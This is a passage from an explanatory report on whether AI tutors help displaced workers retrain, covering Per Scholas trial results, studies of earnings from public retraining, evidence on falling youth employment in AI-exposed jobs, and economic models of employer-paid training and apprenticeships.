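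The effect is so large that exam timing may explain part of it. If passing depended only on reaching a fixed score, users' scores would have to improve by about 0.5 standard deviations (SD) to raise their pass rate from 47% to 67%. The Tennessee pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of maths practice, so 2.2 hours would have given them 0.015 SD. A tutor that concentrates on the hardest questions in one exam should do better than that, but a gain 30 times as large is hard to attribute to learning alone.

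Better preparation can also help learners earn the certificate sooner. A learner who narrowly fails one of the two exams has to study again and rebook, and may miss the one-month limit. A couple more correct answers could save that learner several weeks.

Later results would help to separate these explanations. Suppose that 44 of 100 learners without access and 55 of 100 with access are certified after one month, but that 70 in each group are certified after six months. The tutor would have helped some people qualify sooner without increasing the total who qualified by six months. That would still be useful to a laid-off worker living on savings. If the six-month figures were instead 70 and 81, the tutor would have helped 11 more people to qualify. AIR reports only the one-month result. It could also narrow down the cause by publishing how many people in each group took the exams within the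 month, how many passed at the first attempt, and how they did on the practical questions compared with the other questions.

Both groups took the same 12-week course and one also had the tutor, so the trial does not show that the tutor taught people faster than a course does. It also cannot show how much the hints and feedback mattered, because no group got the same practice questions with a printed sheet of explained answers. Learners had previously lacked explained practice questions, so such a sheet might have achieved much of the gain.

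AIR's *Harnessing AI to Build a Skilled, Competitive Workforce* says that the tutor's realistic scenarios give workers "job-ready skills, not just test-taking knowledge". The published results cover certificates but not how people did at work. One learner told Cade and colleagues about studying in a living room with little idea of what a real fault would be like. A scenario on the same screen may only partly fix that. AIR could test for job-ready skills by asking people from both groups to repair an unfamiliar faulty laptop.

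The tutor had no effect on whether people earned further certificates. This is mild evidence against a broad improvement in learning, since people who had become much better at studying IT might have gone on to the next qualification. But the tutor covered only this course, and two hours of practice is little time to produce such a change. It is less surprising that the tutor had no effect on completion, because hints about networks do not help someone who leaves to look after a sick parent.

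### The missing results on jobs

In *Insights for Policymakers Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024), AIR promised final results for autumn 2025. It later expected results on employment and earnings in May 2026, but these did not appear to be public in early December.

AIR also reports that Per Scholas graduates with an exam-based certificate are about 72% more likely to find a job within four months than learners with no certificate. The certificate probably explains only part of this difference, because certified people may also be more organized, more experienced or better at interviews. Using this figure to estimate the tutor's effect before employment results appear could therefore overstate it.

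Even if the certificate explained the whole employment gap between people with and without one, the tutor's effect on jobs would be small. Suppose that 40% of people without a certificate find a job in four months, compared with about 69% of people with one. The 11 extra certificates per 100 learners in the example would then lead to about three extra jobs, too few for a trial of this size to detect reliably. With half of the learners in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points, or more after accounting for the grouping into cohorts. If AIR eventually finds no clear effect on employment, the tutor may still have helped a few people into work.

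A few extra jobs could be enough to justify the cost. If Per Scholas paid $13.50 for each of 100 learners and three more of them found jobs, each extra job would cost $450. This figure depends on invented rates and an early cost estimate.

### Why so many people never opened it

Before the trial, Cade and colleagues interviewed 12 learners, and 10 said they would use the tutor to study. Interviews like these are a poor guide to actual use. The learners had just tried the tool with a researcher watching, and saying yes did not commit them to using it. During the course, they had to choose it over everything else they could do with a free half hour.

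The 12 interviewees had plenty of alternatives to the tutor. Ten mentioned online videos by teachers such as Professor Messer, seven mentioned their instructors, and seven mentioned the practical labs. In Work Shift, Amin and Johnson say that people did not resist the tutor but preferred tools they already knew. Of the two interviewees who would not have used it, one wanted a quick list of wrong answers rather than a conversation about each step, and the other found the instructions unclear and the voices robotic.

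Small inconveniences could matter too. The prototype was outside Canvas, the website where learners found their course materials, and Cade and colleagues expected take-up to depend on adding it there. Some learners had more than one job and a family, and they could easily put off using a tool that needed a separate introduction until after the exam.

Ignoring the tutor may also have been a reasonable choice. People who already found the practical questions easy had little to gain from it, and others may have needed to memorize terms first. AIR says that more support for adoption may increase the effect, but that depends on whether the non-users would benefit. In the earlier example, if all 45 non-users took up the tutor and gained 20 percentage points, as the users did, the overall rate would rise from 55% to 64%. If none of them benefited, it would stay at 55%. Per Scholas could test this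 by scheduling a tutor session for randomly chosen cohorts and leaving the tutor optional for the rest.

Gupta and MacLellan (2025), in *Intelligent Tutors Beyond K-12*, say that the effect of intelligent tutors on adults has been little studied, especially when people use them as an optional extra.

In response, Per Scholas and AIR now test different ways of introducing a tool and supporting its users, rather than assuming that people will adopt it. Per Scholas also recommends tracking early signs, such as how many learners log in, because employment results take months. These signs can show that nobody is using a tool, but not whether its users are learning.

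They also planned to use the tutor in a remedial course for former learners, who may need it more. AIR describes the course, due to start in 2025 with 150 people, and a study of whether the tutor helps those who did not succeed the first time. The study uses interviews, class records and data from the tutor, which may show what these learners find difficult. It has no comparison group, so it will not show how many would have passed on a second attempt anyway.

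### A career coach in the weekly timetable

Per Scholas then tried a different kind of AI with more than 300 learners. Coach, from the careers organisation CareerVillage, helps people prepare for work and look for jobs. CareerVillage planned two three-month pilots. Per Scholas compared a flexible version, which gave learners more choice over their use of Coach, with one that built Coach into weekly professional development sessions from the start of the course. In the second version, 92% of learners used Coach.

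That is far above the take-up of the tutor, and scheduling is the obvious explanation. Learners used Coach as the week's activity in a session they were already attending, so they did not have to remember to use it in their own time. Staff also had a reason to cooperate, since those who ran the sessions said Coach reduced their preparation time. Many learners also felt more comfortable asking an AI about careers, perhaps because they could ask basic questions without embarrassment.

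But the two figures measure different things. Learners chose whether to open the tutor, while Coach was part of a session they were supposed to attend, and it helped with careers instead of exam questions. Even when a high share of people use a tool at least once, they may use it very little, as happened with Khanmigo in Tennessee.

Per Scholas also reports that 89% of cybersecurity learners in the structured version earned their certificate. Its announcement gives no figure for the flexible version and does not mention random assignment, so the pilots appear to have had no randomized control group. The usual rate of 80% is a poor comparison, because people on a cybersecurity course may start with more experience than those on other courses. Career advice might help someone pass a security exam by keeping them motivated, but it is unclear how else it would help. The pilots are good evidence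 that a timetable gets people to use a tool, but only weak evidence about what they gain from it. Per Scholas says the long-term effect on employment needs more research.

A larger project with AIR extends to the job search. AIR's *Accelerating Careers Through AI* describes tools that help people improve a CV, practise for interviews and check how well their CV matches a vacancy. The first stage compares five combinations of tools and staff support, which could show how much human encouragement people need before they use the software. AIR scheduled a report on this stage for autumn 2026 and the final report for summer 2028.

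In the second stage, Per Scholas will choose one combination and introduce it across its courses. According to AIR's *Helping People Land Better Jobs Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, researchers will then track how many people find work and how long it takes them. Unless some cohorts go without the tools for a while, the researchers will struggle to separate their effect from the effect of changes in the number of entry-level IT vacancies.

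## Does learning faster lead to better pay?

A support agent who loses a job in January and starts on an IT desk in October spends only part of those nine months learning. The rest goes on applying for training, waiting for a place, and looking for work afterwards. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports a national trial of US public job services in which people who completed a course typically started about three months after joining the study and finished five months later. If an AI tutor had halved the teaching time, they would have finished five and a half months after joining instead of eight.

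*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of displaced workers' financial losses to lower pay in their next job rather than to time out of work. Suppose a worker who earned $700 a week spends 20 weeks without work and then takes a job that pays 15% less (all invented figures). The worker loses $14,000 while unemployed and almost $55,000 over ten years from the lower wage. Getting back to work five weeks sooner would save $3,500. A course that led to a job at the old wage would save far more, even if it didn't get the worker back to work any sooner.

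Pay falls partly because some of what a worker knows is useful only in the old job. The agent knew the company's products, its software and whom to ask when a refund got stuck, but a new employer won't pay for that knowledge. An older agent has usually built up more of it and has fewer working years left to earn back the cost of a course. An agent who worked from home in a small town may have no IT desk jobs nearby. Recruiters may also reject applicants who lack a certificate or a year's experience without checking what they can do. A tutor can help an agent earn the certificate, but can't help with most of these other problems.

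### Public training for workers exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2025) measured how retraining affected pay. The study used records of more than 1.6 million individual stays in programmes under the main US public training scheme between 2012 and 2023. Among people who had left jobs exposed to AI, those who trained earned about $1,470 (14%) more a quarter than similar people who got only help with job search. People from less exposed jobs gained more, about $1,950 a quarter.

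In this study, a job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. The main exposure scores date from 2017, before today's language models. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives. Customer service representatives were the largest group of trainees in that fifth.

Training wasn't assigned at random, so Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who got job-search help but no training. For example, the possible matches for a former customer service agent in Ohio who took an IT course and left the programme in 2022 would be people who left in the same year and came from the same broad type of occupation, with about the same exposure to AI. From these, the researchers chose the person most similar in age, sex, race, education, income status and location. The difference between the two people's later earnings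 is one estimate of what the training was worth, and the study averages more than 53,000 such differences for workers from exposed jobs.

Two people of the same age and education can still differ in determination, savings, or whether a partner can look after the children. Caseworkers also decide who gets training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes entry partly random, but a caseworker may well pick the people who seem likeliest to find work. If so, trainees would have gained some of the $1,470 without any teaching. Before the programme, trainees and their matches earned within about $80 a quarter of each other, even though the researchers did not match people on earnings, which suggests the groups were similar. But 30% of the trainees from exposed jobs were working when they joined, compared with 20% of their matches, so the trainees may already have had better job prospects.

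The analysis also covers only 108,215 of the 1.6 million spells, because the rest lacked complete enough records or a match. Everyone in the analysis had found work again, but adding people with no earnings hardly changed the results. The records stop three quarters after the programme, which is too soon to tell whether the gains last.

Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive work gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the average for people from exposed jobs. The study did not measure the return on learning to use AI, because "AI-intensive" again means that AI could do the tasks. Someone who trained to be an office clerk counts, whether or not the job involves any AI. The 29% also compares two groups that only partly overlap, because some of the people who aimed for AI-intensive work came from less exposed jobs. Trainees who aimed for less exposed occupations gained $2,272 a quarter, and those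 who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 54% less than that. Some of the less exposed occupations pay well for reasons that have little to do with AI. Nursing assistants, for example, seem to have gained by qualifying as registered nurses, who need a licence.

Hyman and colleagues ranked 23 groups of occupations by how well people retrained for better-paid and more AI-intensive work. Office and administrative workers, the group that includes support agents, came 22nd. Customer service representatives, the largest occupation in that group, tended to become truck drivers or movers after training. That may still have been a sensible choice, even though moving away from AI lowers a group's rank.

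The study's most encouraging result is that 25–40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that the average trainee moved to work at least as exposed to AI and at least as well paid as the matches' work. But if training had no effect on pay or exposure, about half of occupations would still meet each condition by chance and about a quarter would meet both, which is roughly the low end of the study's range.

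Most of the gain in earnings came from the latest years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that completing a course helps more when employers have to consider people they would usually pass over. But a review they cite, covering more than 200 evaluations, suggests that job programmes work better when jobs are scarce. It is therefore hard to say how much the agent would gain in a year of slow hiring.

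### Per Scholas before it had a tutor

Firmer evidence comes from two trials in which researchers randomly chose which Per Scholas applicants could enrol, long before Per Scholas added the AI tutor to its IT course. The *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, describes both trials. Arnold Ventures also paid for the long follow-up of the second.

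The first trial had 443 participants. In the second year, people with a place in the training earned $19,343, 32% more than the $14,680 earned by those without one. Because the trainees had earned less while they were studying, their gain over the two years was only 15%, which could be due to chance. The earnings figures came from surveys, so they depend on what people remembered and were willing to report.

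The second trial enrolled 700 people between 2011 and 2013 and used official earnings records. Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver* puts the earnings gain over the first seven years at 14–20%. The gain was larger early on and later shrank. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) puts it at 31% for the second and third years.

| Year after the lottery | Per Scholas group | Control group | Gain |
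|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | 6%, possibly chance |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | 5%, possibly chance |

Over ten years, the Per Scholas group earned about $42,000 more per person than the control group, even after subtracting the pay they lost during the course. The programme cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars. Few training programmes have evidence this good. The study of veterans who used the Digital Tutor, for example, had no control group. The smaller gains in years nine and ten may mean that the control group was catching up. They may also be due to chance, because people's earnings spread out over time, which makes small differences harder to detect.

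Per Scholas screened for applicants who were likely to finish the course and do well in IT, but who were not so well qualified that they would easily find a job without it. Both groups had passed this screening before the lottery, so it did not bias the trials, but it does limit who the results apply to. The participants were 31 to 33 years old on average, most were unemployed, and all applied to one site in the Bronx. A 50-year-old agent in a small town might gain much less, or might not get a place.

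### What the successful programmes did besides teaching

The second trial was part of WorkAdvance, a project in which four organisations ran the same kind of programme for different industries. All four raised the share of people who earned a certificate in their field, by between 25 and 46 percentage points. Seven years on, only Per Scholas had clearly raised average earnings, although two of the others had raised the share of people earning at least $40,000, according to *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022). A certificate therefore does not guarantee higher pay. This matters for the AI tutor at Per Scholas, because its only measured success so far is an increase in certificates earned within a month of the course.

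The effect on pay depended a lot on what the certificate was for. About two years after the lottery, Per Scholas had raised the share of people working in IT, a well-paid field, from 18% to 60%. St. Nicks Alliance, in Brooklyn, trained people for environmental clean-up and pest control and got more of them into those jobs, but Katz and colleagues found that these industries paid about the same as the ones people would have worked in anyway. A health-care programme at an Arizona community college helped many more students gain qualifications, but three years later the researchers could not detect any rise in earnings.

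Katz and colleagues trace most of the gains in successful programmes to better-paid jobs rather than to more people in work. They list several things that these programmes did besides teaching the trade:

- They tested applicants' basic skills and motivation before admitting them.
- They taught people how to apply for jobs and behave at work, and helped with personal problems that might make them drop out.
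- They knew local employers, and could vouch for people whose applications a recruiter would otherwise have ignored.

Per Scholas asked employers what to teach and invited them to job fairs and practice interviews. Many of its graduates in the first trial also got internships refurbishing old computers. An AI tutor could help trainees practice for interviews, but it has no track record with local employers, so its recommendation would carry little weight with them.

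An unplanned comparison at two of the WorkAdvance organisations suggests that the teaching matters too, because contacts and encouragement are not enough when the applicant cannot do the job. At first, these organisations tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them. The staff thought this worked badly and largely gave it up. Later participants, who nearly all trained first, seem to have gained more. The difference could be due to chance, and nobody assigned participants to the two approaches by lottery.

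Ordinary public retraining has done less well. Katz and colleagues call its record for displaced workers mixed, with few large and lasting gains. They say the best industry-focused programmes raised earnings more than the national scheme did. In the trial of that scheme, Mathematica and its partners assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to three levels of service. Everyone could use the basic services. One group could also get one-to-one help from staff, and another could get that help and money for training.

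The trial is a weak test of training itself. People who could get the money did not have to take a course, and the others could still train at their own expense or with other funding. The groups therefore differed more in what the scheme would pay for than in what they learned. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, an advocacy group for training, argues that the study was never designed to judge vocational training and contains no conclusion about it.

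The trial did find that staff help raised earnings, by $3,300 to $7,100 per person (7–20%) over the follow-up period, according to a summary published with D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues' 2015 companion report of the same title. This gain is in the same range as Per Scholas's, though over a much shorter period, and it came without a new course. Some displaced workers may therefore need a good adviser more than a tutor.

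### Five weeks saved or two years lost

We can roughly estimate the value of faster learning by combining figures from different programmes, though the result describes no real programme. We assume the worker's new job lasts five years and pays an extra $5,880 a year, four times the quarterly gain of $1,470 that Hyman and colleagues found. The course costs $8,000, as at Per Scholas, and takes 15 weeks, during which the worker gives up a hypothetical wage of $700 a week.

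| | 15-week course, five-year job | 10-week course, five-year job | 15-week course, three-year job | 10-week course, three-year job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | $29,400 | $29,400 | $17,640 | $17,640 |
| Cost of course | −$8,000 | −$8,000 | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Pay given up | −$10,500 | −$7,000 | −$10,500 | −$7,000 |
| What is left | $10,900 | $14,400 | −$860 | $2,640 |

Cutting the course to 10 weeks adds $3,500 to the worker's gain. Losing the job two years sooner removes $11,760, which turns the gain into a small loss. Even a course that took no time would save only $10,500, which is less than the worker loses when the job ends two years sooner.

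For a worker choosing between two courses, how long the new job is likely to last usually matters more than how quickly the course can be finished. Each week cut from the course saves $700, while each extra week in the new job brings in only about $113 more than the worker would have earned otherwise. Saving five weeks is therefore worth about as much as keeping the job for seven more months. But a 15-week course can be shortened by at most 15 weeks, while a job can end years early.

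Different assumptions change the totals more than they change this conclusion. The $5,880 is in 2010 dollars, and US prices have risen by about half since then. The extra pay would be closer to $8,800 a year in today's money, so the worker would gain more overall but also lose more if the job ended early. A shorter course might also cost less to run. If the cost fell in proportion to the course's length, finishing five weeks sooner would save about $2,700 more, still not enough to make up for two lost years.

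The $700 a week is probably too high for someone who would have been unemployed anyway, and a faster course saves workers less if they give up little pay to study. At Per Scholas, 87% of people in the second trial had no job when they joined. Katz and colleagues report that participants gained $28,661 over five years, after subtracting any pay lost during training. The programme cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, which leaves a gain of about $24,000, more than twice the result of the rough sum.

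Nobody has yet shown that an AI tutor can shorten such a course by five weeks, and Per Scholas did not shorten its course when it added an AI tutor. Some course time also goes on practice interviews and meeting employers, and a programme that cut these might lose part of what raised people's pay.

Fast, cheap teaching could shorten the period of higher pay. If thousands of laid-off agents qualified for IT support within a few months, employers would have less reason to pay them well. Katz and colleagues describe how a wage advantage can fade as other trainees enter an occupation. They also cite a French experiment in which people who got help with their job search took some of the jobs that other job seekers would have gotten, but only where work was scarce. A trial with 700 people is too small to affect wages in New York, so its results may overstate the pay gains from a tutor that everyone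 can use. The advantage could end even sooner if the new job is automated too.

### Who can stop earning for 15 weeks?

Supporters of faster training can reasonably reply that the calculation counts only people who take the course. Per Scholas expected students to attend eight hours a day for at least 15 weeks, with up to 20 hours of homework. Many people who would benefit cannot go that long without pay.

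Suppose that 30 of 100 laid-off agents could manage 15 weeks without pay and that 50 could manage 10 weeks. Using the table's figures for a job that lasts five years, the total gain would be $327,000 from the longer course and $720,000 from the shorter one. Each person gains only a third more, but the total more than doubles because 20 more people can take part. These shares are invented, and the extra 20 might be less likely to finish, since a car repair or a sick child can more easily force people with little savings to quit. About 78% of people offered a place completed the course in each of the Per Scholas trials, but all of them had applied knowing how long it would take.

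Learning faster also matters more if jobs don't last. In the table, a worker whose new job ends after three years comes out slightly behind with the 15-week course and slightly ahead with the 10-week one. Someone who expects to retrain several times needs courses short enough to be worth repeating.

A government could get some of the same benefit by paying people while they study. Five weeks at $700 a week would cost $3,500 per person, and the government would not have to wait for a better tutor. Proposals to insure workers against disruption from AI, such as Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, address lost income more directly than any teaching method can.

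The support agent could instead keep earning and study in the evenings. In the first Per Scholas trial, the course took 30 to 35 hours a week for 15 weeks, or about 450 to 525 hours. With six free hours a week, the agent would need 75 to 88 weeks to cover the same hours. A tutor that taught the material in two-thirds of the time would reduce that to 50 to 58 weeks.

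## Will employers still need the people who retrain?

The support agent could spend more than a year of evenings studying and then find that AI does most of the work on the IT desk. An AI tutor that teaches someone to trace a network fault has to be right about which checks to run, what the results mean and which repair to try. A model that gets these right can probably handle the call itself if the caller can describe the fault in a chat and a technician could fix it over a remote connection.

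Clear tasks, plenty of worked examples and a quick way to check the result make a skill easy to teach with software, but also easy to automate. A simulated laptop that shows whether a learner has repaired the connection can also show whether a model has. In a comment on *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent article about who will train junior staff, a reader argues that skills with a clear definition and a clear test are the easiest to train and also the ones AI is best at replacing. Once a model is good enough, a company can use it on every call at once, whereas 1,000 displaced agents each have to learn the skill. Better tutors might then mostly prepare people for jobs that are about to disappear.

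### Knowing a job and doing it

An AI may know enough to teach a job but still be unable to do it. Sherlock could coach technicians, but the Air Force still needed people to repair its test stations. An IT technician replaces batteries and cables, and checks that anyone asking for a new password works for the company. Some employers also want a person to be responsible for the result. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) note in *Managing the Human Fallback* that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google but engineers approve it, and that underwriters still sign off on risks scored by a model.

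This explains why some jobs should survive, but there may be few of them. If hands-on repairs and approvals take up 30% of the hours on a ten-person IT desk and AI does the rest, the employer needs only three people. The other seven will have to look for work elsewhere, where employers could also use AI instead of hiring them.

Cheaper support could also increase demand for it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how much more of the service customers buy. If AI halves the staff time that each request takes, employment holds steady only if the number of requests doubles. Lower prices won't double the number of password resets people need, but they might lead a small firm that has never had an IT desk to start paying for one.

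An AI tutor may be able to teach work it can't do, just as a running coach can train runners who are faster than the coach. Checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, software can't pull cable through a ceiling, but it can test whether an office network works after a trainee has wired it. However, trials of tutors built on language models have mostly measured exam answers, code and written conversation, all of which AI can produce. There is little evidence yet on how well these tutors teach anything else.

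### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records from the company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, a shortfall of 19%. Customer support and software development were among the occupations where young workers lost ground. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

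The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. This is worse for someone trying to get into IT support than for someone already working in it.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between them.

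| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, possibly chance |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. If something other than AI hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But AI may threaten graduate jobs because it is good at what people learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

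Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) blame interest rates, overhiring by technology firms or a market with little hiring or firing. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic, and a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

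*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when it counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Both results could be right, because a graduate who can't find work in customer support and takes a warehouse job is still employed, but not in an exposed occupation.

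The payroll study groups people by age, so it can't show how employers treat a 45-year-old beginner. The agent's experience may help less than the overall figures suggest, because in occupations where few workers have degrees, the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience gives less protection to workers without degrees.

They also distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remained after they adjusted for education. An AI tutor mostly teaches codified knowledge, which supports the objection. The agent already has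 tacit knowledge of how to handle callers, but will need to work on real faults and learn from experienced colleagues to gain tacit knowledge of networks.

### Companies that hired people back

Few American workers report losing a job to AI so far. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, done for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why an employer let them go. The survey question also misses people who applied for jobs that employers decided not to fill, and most of the harm to young workers seems to have happened this way.

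Some companies have automated work and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted it had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had fallen short.

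Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Gartner's survey of service leaders may show a similar share, if its figures for cuts and rehiring both refer to everyone surveyed. But a company that cuts 100 agents and rehires ten counts as a reversal, so these figures are a poor measure of how many jobs came back.

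Rehiring also favours people who already know the work. Ford wanted experienced workers, and a support centre that regrets its cuts will probably call its former agents before considering anyone new. For some laid-off agents, waiting for that call may be better than retraining, especially if they can take other work meanwhile. Such rehiring is weaker evidence that an IT desk will want beginners.

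IBM is a more encouraging case for beginners. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM's AI agent answers 94% of questions to its personnel department and that the company is tripling graduate hiring. A company can evidently automate routine questions and still hire more new staff, though the graduates may do quite different work.

### Moving to trades, care and teaching

Some young workers are avoiding office jobs exposed to AI. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who watched AI take over tasks from his summer internship and became a primary school teacher instead. Enrolment in Teach for America, which places new teachers in schools, rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025. Applications to another teacher training programme rose by 30% in 2026. The number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships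 grew by 20% between 2022 and 2024. Enrolment is rising in health courses and falling in computer science.

Yoder warns that researchers know little about how many people are changing course because of AI. These figures also describe young people choosing a first career, who have different options from a laid-off agent with a mortgage.

An AI tutor could teach the theory in these occupations, such as how to choose a cable size, calculate a drug dose or plan a reading lesson. Simulated practice could prepare a trainee nurse for a frightened patient or a new teacher for an angry parent. But a trainee electrician also has to wire a panel while someone competent watches, and a trainee nurse has to look after real patients before qualifying. Talking to one simulated parent also does little to prepare a new teacher to manage a class of 25 children.

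AI may be able to teach the least about the jobs it is least able to do. If a third of a two-year course is theory and an AI tutor halves the time this takes, the course shrinks from 24 months to 20. That is a useful saving, but the remaining 16 months of practical work still require a workshop, ward or classroom, and an experienced person with time to supervise.

### Who has a reason to pay?

General training, such as studying for an IT certificate, is valued by other employers, while firm-specific training, such as learning one company's refund system, is valued only by the present employer. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that in a competitive market workers pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn. An employer that paid for it would have to raise the worker's wage afterwards or lose the worker to a rival. Employers have more reason to share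 the cost of firm-specific training, because rivals gain nothing from it.

High turnover makes training an even worse investment for the employer. If a support centre loses 60% of its agents each year, and each is equally likely to leave in any month, the average agent stays for about 13 months. A $5,000 course that made an agent's work worth $3,600 more a year (both figures are invented) would return only about $3,900 before the agent left, even if the centre never raised the agent's pay. With 20% turnover, the average agent would stay for about four and a half years and the course would return about $16,000.

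An AI assistant suits the high-turnover centre better because it helps every new agent straight away, and the centre keeps it when agents leave. The centre has even less reason to teach IT support, since an agent who learns it will probably leave for a job that pays more.

A laid-off agent is in a harder position, because the old employer gains nothing from the course and the next employer is unknown. A cheap tutor helps, since most people could afford a few dollars for lessons. But the largest cost of retraining is often the pay people give up while they study or start again in an entry-level job, and a cheaper tutor doesn't cover that.

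### Keeping workers ready for when AI fails

Employers still have a reason to build workers' skills after they automate, because someone has to take over when the AI fails. In a study that Singh and colleagues cite, doctors who had become used to AI help during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. A support centre whose agents only watch an AI could face the same problem when the system crashes.

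Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. A firm has an AI that outperforms the worker when it functions but sometimes fails, and decides how much of the work to pass through the worker anyway. Involving the worker lowers output today and builds skill for later. In the model, the amount learned is proportional to

involvement × p(1 − p) × (AI's ability − worker's ability)

where p is the chance that the AI fails. A worker learns most per hour of involvement from an AI that works some of the time and fails some of the time. If the AI fails in 10% of cases, p(1 − p) is 0.09. If an improved version fails in 1%, it is about 0.01, so the same involvement teaches only a ninth as much. More reliable AI therefore makes human backup both less necessary and harder to maintain.

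The last term favours beginners, who have the most to learn. A firm that didn't have to worry about workers leaving would involve its least skilled workers most. But when workers can move between firms, employers also use interesting work to attract them. This can shift employers' effort towards the most skilled workers, whose extra skill is worth most to other employers. That would be bad for someone new to the IT desk.

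Employers could also free-ride on each other's training. In one numerical example, one of two identical firms ends up building its workers' skills, while the other does no training, hires later from the same pool of workers, and earns about 4% more per worker. If that happened widely, each employer would wait for others to train people.

The model is not based on data, and its results depend on assumptions such as equal pay across firms. But a displaced worker might use it to decide what to ask at an interview, such as how much of the work people still do themselves and how new staff learn to handle what the AI can't. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

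### Apprentices with nothing simple to do

New workers have traditionally received training in return for doing dull tasks for less than the work is worth. Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. On an IT desk, a junior might handle password resets all week in return for an hour with the network specialist. Garicano's co-author Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". If AI does the resets, the junior can no longer trade that work for the specialist's time.

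AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives employers a reason to train them. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) weighs these effects using one ratio, the value of a trained worker who uses AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), apprenticeships are at least as profitable for employers as they were before AI. If it is below e, apprenticeships are at risk but may still survive.

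For example, if AI alone could do $40,000 worth of IT support a year, a trained technician with AI would have to produce about $109,000 worth for the apprenticeship to be safe. If the AI improved and could do $60,000 worth, the technician would have to produce about $163,000 worth.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose that a novice works unpaid and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The employer has to hold back enough knowledge to make staying worthwhile. With an interest rate of r and t years of training left, the novice can have at most e^(−rt) of a trained worker's skill. Over an apprenticeship of T years, the unpaid work is worth T × e^(−rT) to the employer in today's money, which is greatest when T = 1/r. The employer then teaches the novice 1/e, or 37%, of full skill for nothing at the start. AI leaves the employer with less knowledge to exchange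 for work only if AI alone can do more than 37% of what a trained worker does. Below that level, it replaces only skills that the employer was giving away.

Training then gets shorter, but employers also earn less from each apprentice, and they may stop taking apprentices if AI keeps improving. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the whole economy, where automation also changes which experts novices learn from, and therefore how much expertise passes to the next generation.

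Rayo suggests that apprentices could accept low pay for longer, that governments could offer grants or loans, or that universities could train people to the point where they add something to what AI can do from their first day at work. A 45-year-old, though, has less time than a school leaver to make up for years of low pay. An AI tutor might do part of the universities' job more cheaply, but it would have to teach well beyond the simple tasks.

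### Money for courses or money to live on

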